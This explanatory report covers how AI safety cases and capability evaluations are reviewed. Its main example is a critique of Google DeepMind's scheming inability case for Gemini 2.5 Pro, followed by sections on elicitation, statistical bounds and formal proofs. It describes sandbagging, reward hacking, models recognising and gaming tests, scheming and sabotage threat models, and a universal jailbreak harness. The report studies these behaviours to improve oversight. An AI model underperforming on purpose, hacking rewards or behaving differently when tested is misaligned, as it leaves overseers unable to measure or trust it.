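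Google DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successors to the model for four months, but it did not tie this period to any measurable condition. The reviewers see a deeper problem in that the case depends on the model lacking abilities that the developer is working to create. Situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, and stealth draws on planning and an understanding of other minds, both of which customers also want. Barrett and colleagues want a developer to name in advance the changes that would end a case, such as a new version, a jump in test scores or a wider deployment.

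Google DeepMind repeated the tests for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, and reported in November 2025 that the model had solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. It did not change its conclusion. For these runs, it gave the model extra software to help it plan and reflect, which partly addresses the complaint about testing the language model alone. The scores are now a year old and don't cover any of the Gemini 4 models.

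### Drawing up separate routes to harm

A reviewer who starts from the developer's list of threats will probably check how well the developer handled each one and overlook any that are missing. Google DeepMind considered three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or human decisions. Barrett's team developed four routes to harm of their own. In two of them, a model now in use weakens the company's defences and a later model does the damage. The current model may do this deliberately, or it may happen because staff hand over so much work that they no longer understand their own systems. In the other two, the model causes the harm directly, either because it is misaligned or because an employee makes a mistake.

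In the case of the employee's mistake, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to a live cloud service. The assistant changes some settings, and a colleague approves the change without spotting the risk. The service then collapses under ordinary traffic, knocking hospitals and payment systems offline. The model needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this, so the outage would still have happened even if Google DeepMind had measured both abilities perfectly.

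Whether this is a flaw in the case depends on the claim. It contradicts the broad wording in the diagram, but a claim about scheming does not cover accidents. A reviewer therefore needs to settle the claim's wording before looking for routes to harm.

The team judged the drift into over-reliance "highly plausible" without strong oversight. It rated the plausibility of deliberate weakening of defences as low to moderate, but rising. The team reached these ratings through group discussion, with no inside knowledge of how Google DeepMind works. It had also read the company's paper before drawing up its routes, so its list was less independent than the one it recommends.

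The routes also help a reviewer decide how demanding to be. Engineers in other industries base this on how severe the harm could be, how many people are exposed to it and how easily someone could control it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team found that severity was high, exposure was potentially high and controllability was uncertain. They argue that such a system would face the strictest requirements in aviation or car-making, including numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

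### Checking each inference

The first premise depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled its support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They then looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither disaster required skill at concealment, because someone already had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed.

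These examples refute the claim as written, but they are weaker evidence against a more careful version. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's was well above it, though it might not count as severe under Google DeepMind's looser description. Both were also accidents, and Google DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, which colleagues would try to stop if they noticed it. The reviewers mention a better example only in an appendix. At the French bank Société Générale, a trader deliberately concealed his positions and lost billions of euros before the bank found out in 2008. A few more cases like that, involving insiders of ordinary skill, would be stronger evidence against the premise than more examples of accidents.

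Google DeepMind cited expert consensus for the claim that a model would need at least basic situational awareness. It relied on a 2022 report by Cotra and a paper by Ngo and others. According to Barrett and colleagues, these sources show that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but do not establish that "basic" awareness is the right minimum. Ngo and others also describe failures that require no situational awareness.

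Because the company argues that harm requires both abilities, the "or" in the second premise means it only has to show that the model lacks one. If a reviewer is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and treats the two as independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 96%. If either ability alone were enough for severe harm, the company would have to show that the model lacks both, and the chance of that is only 64%. The reviewers want the company to argue that the model lacks both, since a model with stealth alone might receive the information it needs, and one with awareness alone might persuade staff to trust it too far. Independence is also doubtful, because poor elicitation or sandbagging could spoil both sets of tests at once, and the second set would then add little protection.

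The reviewer must also judge how strongly the test results support the claim that the model lacks each ability. The team used the idea behind the likelihood ratio but graded the support in words, because numbers would have been subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Broad claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate | It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
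| Situational awareness | The model does not reliably show the behaviours these tasks measure | Moderate | It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The safety case depends on the broad claims about situational awareness and stealth. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check whether a model notices that it must edit a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. The reviewers consider two of the five stealth tests informative. In one of the other three, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, but the reviewers think this measures persuasion more than stealth.

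The two graders found that grading forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful. A regulator short of staff could skip the formal grading and still ask, for each test, what else could explain the result.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

Two members of the team each took one branch of the argument, looked for reasons to doubt every step, and then criticised the other's work. They attached each defeater to the claim it threatens, so that the developer can see what an answer would have to address. The published list has 20 entries, and Google DeepMind had already raised ten of them in its own paper. These are a few of them:

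| Claim | Reason to doubt it | Who raised it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm | The argument covers only scheming | Reviewers | A narrower claim, or arguments about other routes |
| Severe harm requires both abilities | The deployment may supply what the model lacks | Reviewers | Thresholds based on a description of the whole system |
| AI systems face oversight as strong as employees do | Economic pressure may lead the developer to check AI work less closely | Google DeepMind | A case limited to settings with specified oversight |
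| The stealth tests reflect real scheming | The tasks may be too specific, and differ from real sabotage | Google DeepMind | More varied tests, or an argument that the results carry over |
| The model does worse than people at stealth | The human comparison groups were very small | Google DeepMind | Not specified; larger groups would help |

A list like this gives equal weight to a small sample and a missing argument. A counter-case combines related doubts into an argument that the developer has not justified its conclusion, and it does not need to show that harm will happen. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases.

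In their first counter-case, the reviewers criticise the use of evaluations. Google DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging, tested a narrow range of behaviour and relied almost entirely on one kind of evidence. It also based a claim about what a model could do on tests that record what it did. The reviewers add that when nobody understands how a system works, behavioural tests alone cannot give enough confidence for such a serious decision.

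The second concerns human oversight. The company did not describe who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut it down. AI agents are also harder to supervise than employees because they work faster, can produce more than people have time to read and, as copies of one model, may all share the same fault. Human reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right.

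In the third, the team argues that evidence about a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. A regulator would want to know how the company controls changes to a model after testing, how it protects the test software from tampering, who can veto a release and whether the safety staff are competent.

The first and third counter-cases each need only one strong point to succeed, while the second relies on its points taken together. Google DeepMind needs every step of its argument to hold. This difference is fair because the developer bears the burden of proof, and because the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe in order to offset the developer's confirmation bias. But a counter-case that needs only one strong point is also fairly easy to write. The third would probably succeed against most safety cases for AI published so far, so a regulator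 can learn more from it about what to ask of every developer than about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second weakens this particular safety case more, because the comparison with employees is the company's main reason for setting the stealth threshold so high. If the threshold is lower, poor results on the stealth tests are less reassuring.

### The doubt that remains

A developer can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. Otherwise someone has to accept the residual risk. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its ten defeaters were important but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate the residual risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. Assurance 2.0 requires both, so the team did not assign a level of confidence to the top-level claim.

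Every frontier AI system would probably fail this standard if it were used as a pass mark, since nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for one. The standard is more useful for sorting doubts by how they can be addressed. More money and time would fix the small human comparison groups. Economic pressure on oversight calls for a narrower claim, such as "For the next four months, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used by these teams with these tools and this monitoring, is very unlikely to cause losses above $1 billion by scheming." Sandbagging is harder to address because a developer can make it less likely but may not be able to rule it out. For such doubts, the recipient should expect an estimate of the risk and the name of the person who accepted it.

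The team noticed many of the main problems on first reading, and those with the most experience of AI and safety engineering noticed the most. Barrett and colleagues write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing descriptions. Four person-months is therefore a poor estimate of the time a regulator would need for a first refusal. It is closer to the time needed to do some of the developer's work, since the reviewers had to supply the definition of severe harm, the system description and the risk analysis themselves.

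### What the review left open

The two sides had little contact. Phuong clarified the top-level claim before the project began, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers therefore could not tell whether the missing documents did not exist or were simply unpublished. A hazard log or a detailed account of internal monitoring would resolve several of their objections. The reviewers also could not determine whether the case had influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, but they did not establish that the model was dangerous, and the conclusion may still be true.

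Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Its revised policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out on 17 April, six days before the date on the review, so it is not a response to the published criticism. The new version replaces the exploratory misalignment thresholds with a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches that level, the company will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk. It requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of the higher, "critical" levels.

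If a model is below both kinds of level, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This one-sentence inability argument relies on the inference that Barrett's team spent months examining. The inference can now support a release without anyone writing a safety case, so a regulator who wants to see the reasoning will have to ask for it. The threshold may also be hard to check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, calls the threshold's definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

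Google DeepMind has since given some attention to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, at least for weapons risks. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a section on sandbagging in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Whether AI should follow older practice

Barrett's team compared one safety case with the practice of other industries. Feakins and colleagues make the same comparison for the whole field. AI researchers recommend safety cases because safety-critical industries use them. Feakins and colleagues' central argument is that if the researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' track record no longer supports the recommendation, and the researchers should call what they produce something else.

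The first of the omitted techniques is hazard analysis. An engineer lists the events that could cause harm, removes each hazard where possible, and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. Whoever is responsible for the system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case explains and defends this work. Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers tend to start instead with a dangerous ability and ask whether the model has it. They also object to claims that cite evidence without an argument connecting the two. In one published template for cyberattack risks, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks is linked directly to test results. Barrett's team found the same gap in Google DeepMind's diagram, where nothing explains why the stealth tests are a good proxy for real scheming.

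A defender of AI safety cases can reply that engineers choose an aircraft engine's parts for known properties, whereas developers often learn what a language model can do only after training it, so they have to rely more on testing the finished product. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this. They expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, doubt that mathematical proofs of correctness are feasible for such complex systems, and acknowledge that AI lacks the industry standards from which engineers in other fields derive their safety requirements.

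Buhl and colleagues also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, so departing from the older practice is not in itself a defect. A critic who objects to a missing step should show what it would have changed. In the Gemini review, the reviewers did this for hazard analysis by listing routes to harm themselves and finding some that required neither of the abilities Google DeepMind had tested. There is less evidence of this kind for other objections, such as the one to writing separate cases for separate stages of training. A company can use a case for one stage to decide whether to begin the next, as long as someone also checks how the stages fit together.

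One of the remedies is hard to apply to the most extreme harms. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, which makes even a negligible probability intolerable. They turn to the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they achieve. But if the severity is infinite, no cost is out of proportion, so the company may never stop. Someone still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum probability for it.

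Developers have adopted some of the older practice. Google DeepMind now provides for updating safety cases after release when monitoring or incidents provide new information, and sends significant changes back for internal review. This partly meets the demand for a safety case that is maintained throughout the system's life. But the company still does not require a case until a model reaches a critical level, and by then it has made most of the design decisions that Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to influence.

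## What test results can and cannot support

Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's tests gave stronger support to narrow claims about what Gemini 2.5 Pro did than to broad claims about what it could do. Most ability tests have this weakness, because a success is more conclusive than a failure. If Heron takes over a practice network, it has the ability to do so, but if it fails 200 times, the developer knows only that 200 attempts of that kind did not work.

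*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this in terms of bounds. A success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure sets no upper bound, because more training, better software or a different way of asking might still lead to success. The paper argues that more thorough testing cannot remove this limit while evaluators can observe only a model's behaviour. That is right if the aim is to prove that a model lacks an ability, but a run of failures can still make a reviewer more confident that the ability is absent, as in the earlier calculation for Heron.

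Successes also need checking, because a model may have seen the answers in training or engaged in reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it expects the model to complete with a given reliability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking.

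### Elicitation

Much elicitation work goes into the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them over several attempts.

Scores also depend on the budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget tested. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at that point. A recipient should therefore ask for results at several budgets. If scores level off as the budget grows, that is some evidence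 that a larger budget would not help, though a new harness could still raise them.

A low success rate may also understate the risk. If Heron succeeded in 2% of attempts and each attempt cost $50, a success would cost $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. This is why OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate, where evaluators can measure both.

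For misuse, evaluators only have to find the capabilities that an attacker could find. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, especially if evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further. Most of that advantage is lost if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. No comparable standard exists for a model acting on its own aims, because it might use abilities that no human tester brought out.

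### Proxy tasks and real dangers

Evaluators use proxy tasks to test whether a model helps an amateur build a biological weapon, because letting an amateur try would be irresponsible. A reader has to judge how closely each proxy task resembles building a real weapon.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. The most common kind was a set of written questions with fixed answers. These sets varied considerably in relevance, and some resembled a science quiz. In one, evaluators inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked the model to find them, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it asks about practical problems that virologists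 learn to solve through experience. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average on its questions in their own specialities.

Even a very good written test leaves out manual skill and access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles to building a weapon. Ho and Berg think the sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, and note that many people already have laboratory access. They expect that only physical trials, in which people work at a bench with and without a model's help, could settle much of this. But those trials may overstate a model's help by supplying equipment an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it by ending after weeks when an attacker could persist for years.

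The usefulness of a proxy also depends on which claim it supports. A developer arguing that a model is not dangerous needs a task that is easier than the real one and that an attacker could not avoid. If the model fails such a task after strong elicitation, it probably cannot provide that part of an attack plan. An evaluator arguing that a model is dangerous needs a task at least as hard as the real one. Many biological question sets are easier than building a weapon, so a high score on them does not settle whether a model is dangerous, although a low score is reassuring.

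If the developer publishes too little, a recipient may not be able to judge how well a test result matches the claim it is meant to support. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic defined significant additional risk as five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. Ho and Berg point out that this could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but the published document did not give the range.

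### From the test to use

A proxy can closely resemble the danger and still be a poor predictor of what happens outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on benchmarks with the length of tasks that models complete in real work at OpenAI and Google. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, because the benchmark figure is an estimate derived from a general index of model scores and the companies did not use METR's tasks. But a gap that large is hard to explain by differences in method alone. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while much of a company's work does not.

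A regulator would be mistaken to divide every dangerous score by 33, because Naam's comparison concerns ordinary research and engineering. Some attacks have the kind of clear test of success that suits current models. An intruder, for example, knows at once whether a password works. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may perform much better in the real world than in a controlled test, because people find approaches the evaluators never tried. A developer that wants to discount a worrying score because real work is messier needs evidence about the particular harm.

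### Sandbagging

Evaluators also have to consider whether a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators could detect this. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models odd but harmless behaviors, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead a second team. That team had to identify which models were sandbagging, without knowing how the first team had trained any of them.

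The investigators misjudged most of the models, whether they could only study and prompt them or could also train them. Reading transcripts worked badly, partly because the most convincing sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model. Measuring the models' internal activity worked better, but the models' odd habits caused false alarms.

Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. When the investigators trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, it regained its full performance. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is can ask for its score after such training, and may not need to know why the first score was low.

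The models in these tests were deliberately made to sandbag, or underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging controlled by a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging a model does for its own reasons, and that they tested few models. Training a model to stop sandbagging also requires correct answers, and Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluators will not have these for dangerous methods that no human has discovered. An outside evaluator also needs permission to train the model, which ordinary access through a website does not provide.

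An easier check comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. A patient who has truly forgotten the answers to a multiple-choice test should score about as well as someone guessing. Scoring much worse requires knowing the right answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models instructed to underperform on this kind of test tended to favour answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. A score far below chance would still be strong evidence of sandbagging, but a score near chance does not rule it out.

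### Models that recognise a test

A model can distort a test only if it at least suspects that it is being tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of tests and real use and asked 12 models which were which. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers in the study scored higher than its predecessors.

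Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. The fact that a model noticed the test is therefore not enough reason on its own to discard a result.

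A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the number of times models mention being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise a test.

An evaluation of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, shows how to report that a model may have recognised a test. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, which is evidence against sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). But in 52% of these samples, Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. A reader who saw only the scores would be too confident that the model was honest, because it may have realised that Apollo was testing its honesty.

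*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The decision was reasonable, because if a misaligned model would behave as well in the test as an aligned one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's view of the model's alignment.

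Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also try to reduce the effect of test recognition. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. A developer could report results with and without this adjustment. If the two sets of results agree, recognition probably matters less, provided that the adjustment also works on models not trained for the experiment.

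### What clean trials show about rare events

Even with perfect elicitation and an honest model, the number of trials limits what a developer can claim about rare harms. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of a harmful outcome, such as a safeguard giving way, and no trial affects another. The probability that *n* trials all run clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

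$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when *p* is small. So 300 trials with no successes give an upper bound of about 1%, and Heron's 200 give 1.5%. If 10,000 unskilled users each made one attempt of the kind tested, the developer could not rule out 150 successes. The bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower, since that probability also depends on what the reader believed before seeing the results.

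Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets the limit of acceptable risk at one in ten million per year. Even if each trial could represent a year of Heron's use, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

Testing several barriers separately can reduce the number of trials a developer needs, but only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose an attacker has to get past three barriers, and 300 trials of each without a failure bound its failure rate at 1%. If the barriers are independent, multiplying the bounds limits the rate at which all three fail together to one in a million, after only 900 trials. Barriers often do not fail independently, because an attacker who gets past the first is likely to be more skilled than average, and the same trick may defeat all three.

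The 3/*n* bound is also too optimistic when there are attackers, because it treats each attempt as a random draw, while an attacker searches for a method that works and then reuses it. When experts at the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got prohibited help across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the pattern throughout a conversation. Many attempts by ordinary testers without a failure would be little evidence of how much risk someone with such a tool poses. OpenAI recommends matching the test to the attacker being considered, and notes that giving testers too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

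An attacker without a clever method can still break a model by trying repeatedly. Gray Swan put the chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt at 5.7%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one break in ten attempts would be 44%.

Correlated failures also weaken the bound. If the 300 trials consist of ten tasks with 30 attempts each, and all the attempts at a task turn out alike, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26% rather than 1%. Real attempts are rarely that similar, so the true figure would lie between the two. A recipient can narrow the range by asking how many distinct tasks the evaluators used and how they chose them.

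The bound also applies only to the test conditions. Barnett and Thiergart accept statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, but real tasks do not come from such a set. A new tool, a longer memory or a different group of users can change *p* without changing the model. Graders can also miss harmful outcomes, and if they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### When a test is too easy

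A benchmark saturates when models score at or near the maximum. Its scores then no longer distinguish a model that can barely pass from a much stronger one, and a developer can no longer use a low score to argue that a model lacks an ability.

Ho and Berg found that most of the published biological question sets had reached this point by mid-2025. The results could no longer reassure developers, but Ho and Berg still did not consider them strong evidence that models could enable an amateur to build a weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter safeguards because "clearly ruling out" the relevant risks was no longer possible. Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified. In safety case terms, Anthropic had to replace an inability argument with a safeguards argument.

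In January, METR (2026) had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of them. Its upper estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times its central estimate. METR said it needed more long tasks to narrow such ranges and avoid saturation.

METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

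The new tasks again leave some room for more capable models to score higher, but scoring them relies on people's judgement. A computer can check whether code runs, whereas METR's staff have to decide whether an evaluation is useful. Other experts might disagree with them, and a regulator cannot repeat the test simply by rerunning the software.

The scale is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's series is therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than that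 a particular model is below a fixed threshold, such as 40-hour tasks.

When tests can no longer rule out an ability, developers turn to surveys and expert judgement. Anthropic, for example, has surveyed its own staff. People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers, but they may also have a stake in the answer and may interpret a vague question in different ways. A recipient can't check a claim such as "experts judged this unlikely" without the exact question, the number of people who answered and the reasons they gave.

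### Proofs that a recipient can check

A regulator or auditor who receives test results has to trust the developer to some extent, since the developer could run a test ten times and report only the best result. A machine-checked proof requires much less trust. Its author states a claim about a program in a precise formal language and writes out every step of the argument. A small program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects each step. A regulator can run the checker itself, so it does not need to trust the proof's author, whether that is a person or an AI system.

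*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic used its model Claude in October to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 widely used open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Many of the details appear in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It automatically converted each test into a formal statement, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause the crash.

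Testing could not have established this, because there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs of that size and even a trillion trials without a failure would cover almost none of them. The 3/*n* rule does not apply to a proof, because a proof covers every input its statement includes.

The statement is narrower than "these 123 libraries are secure", however. It says that a particular test program, built from the library for a type of processor called RISC-V and running as a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to the size limit. Each of these conditions leaves something out:

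- A library may contain functions that the test program never uses.
- An application may run several threads at once, or run on another type of processor.
- A program can give a wrong answer without any memory error. OpenNET reports a separate proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, which is a stronger claim.
- Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way, and where it repaired a library before proving the property, people still running the old version do not benefit from the proof.

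The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than any regulator could read. The checker verifies them, but someone still has to read the statements they prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but their point is sound. A flawless proof can still be of an irrelevant statement, just as a test of Heron alone is irrelevant when the danger is a person working with it.

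Faults can also lie outside the part that a proof covers. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a version of zlib verified with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Testing the program with unusual inputs revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside the program. Anthropic reduced this kind of gap by proving properties of the compiled code, so a reader does not have to trust the compiler but still has to trust the proof checker and the formal description of how the processor works.

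A review published by the Ethereum Foundation shows how a recipient can check such a claim. It covers SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, and lists what its developers proved and what they assumed. The assumptions include the correctness of Lean's core and of the developers' translation of the official RISC-V specification, as well as less common ones, such as the consistency of the system's memory. The reviewer searched the code for axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. This matters because a checker will accept a proof that assumes the claim in dispute.

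Nobody can yet state "Heron will not enable a severe cyberattack" formally, let alone prove it. But a safety case also depends on ordinary software, such as the programs that isolate a model, control access to it and record what it does, and proofs about that software could support parts of the case. For example, Heron's developer claims that the website gives no access to the model's internals. A proof that the program handling users' requests cannot have a memory error would rule out one way of breaking in, but it would not protect against an employee with a stolen password.

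The table sets out the strongest claim that each type of evidence can support by itself.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a dangerous task | The model can do this task with these tools and this budget | A shortcut in the scoring; answers seen in training |
| Failure on a dangerous task after strong elicitation | Attackers with less skill, money and access are unlikely to succeed with this model | A better harness or larger budget; sandbagging |
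| Failure on an easier task that the attack requires | The model probably cannot supply that step | A route that avoids the step; a person who can supply it; sandbagging |
| *n* clean, independent trials | The rate of harm under the same conditions is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence | Adaptive attackers; correlated trials; changed conditions; outcomes that graders missed |
| Expert attack on safeguards, without a break | The safeguards resist attackers of this skill and budget | A reusable jailbreak; a more capable attacker |
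| Good behaviour in an alignment test | The model behaves well in situations like these | Evidence that it recognised the test and acts differently elsewhere |
| Maximum score on a saturated benchmark | The model can do tasks as hard as those in the benchmark | Answers seen in training; no upper bound follows in any case |
| Survey or expert judgement | Informed people hold this view for the reasons they give | A vague question; a stake in the answer; contrary test results |
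| Machine-checked proof | The stated property holds in every case the statement covers | A statement that misses the danger; a false assumption; different code in use |

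## Checking whether a risk report supports its conclusion

A reader can match a test result to the claim it supports only if the developer has described the test. In a risk report, the developer combines many results with other evidence into a rating such as "very low". To check it, a reader has to find out what the developer did and observed, and then judge whether that justifies the rating.

### What a developer has to disclose

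STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a checklist of the information outsiders need to interpret a model's score on a chemical or biological benchmark. Tegan McCaslin and seven co-authors published it in 2025 after consulting experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 questions, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as the questions about human graders and the questions about automated graders.

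| Subject | What the developer should report | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The ability and threat concerned; scores that would rule danger in or out; a sample question and answer | Whether the test resembles any part of an attack |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions; origin of the grading criteria; who or what graded; how well graders agreed | Whether a high score reflects skill or lenient marking |
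| Elicitation | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; prompts, tools and other methods | Whether the model could have done better |
| Performance | Average or best score; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions | Whether a difference between two models is real |
| Comparison | Human scores, with who took part and how; or another comparison and the reason for using it | Whether a score is high or low |
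| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; results that would have changed it; expected near-term progress; time allowed for analysis before release; disagreements | Whether the developer would ever have reached a different conclusion |

STREAM covers only benchmarks, not trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help or exercises in which experts attack the safeguards. A developer could also fully answer every STREAM question about a test that has little to do with building a weapon.

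In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the evaluation reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because the three were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Some other companies had published nothing for their leading models.

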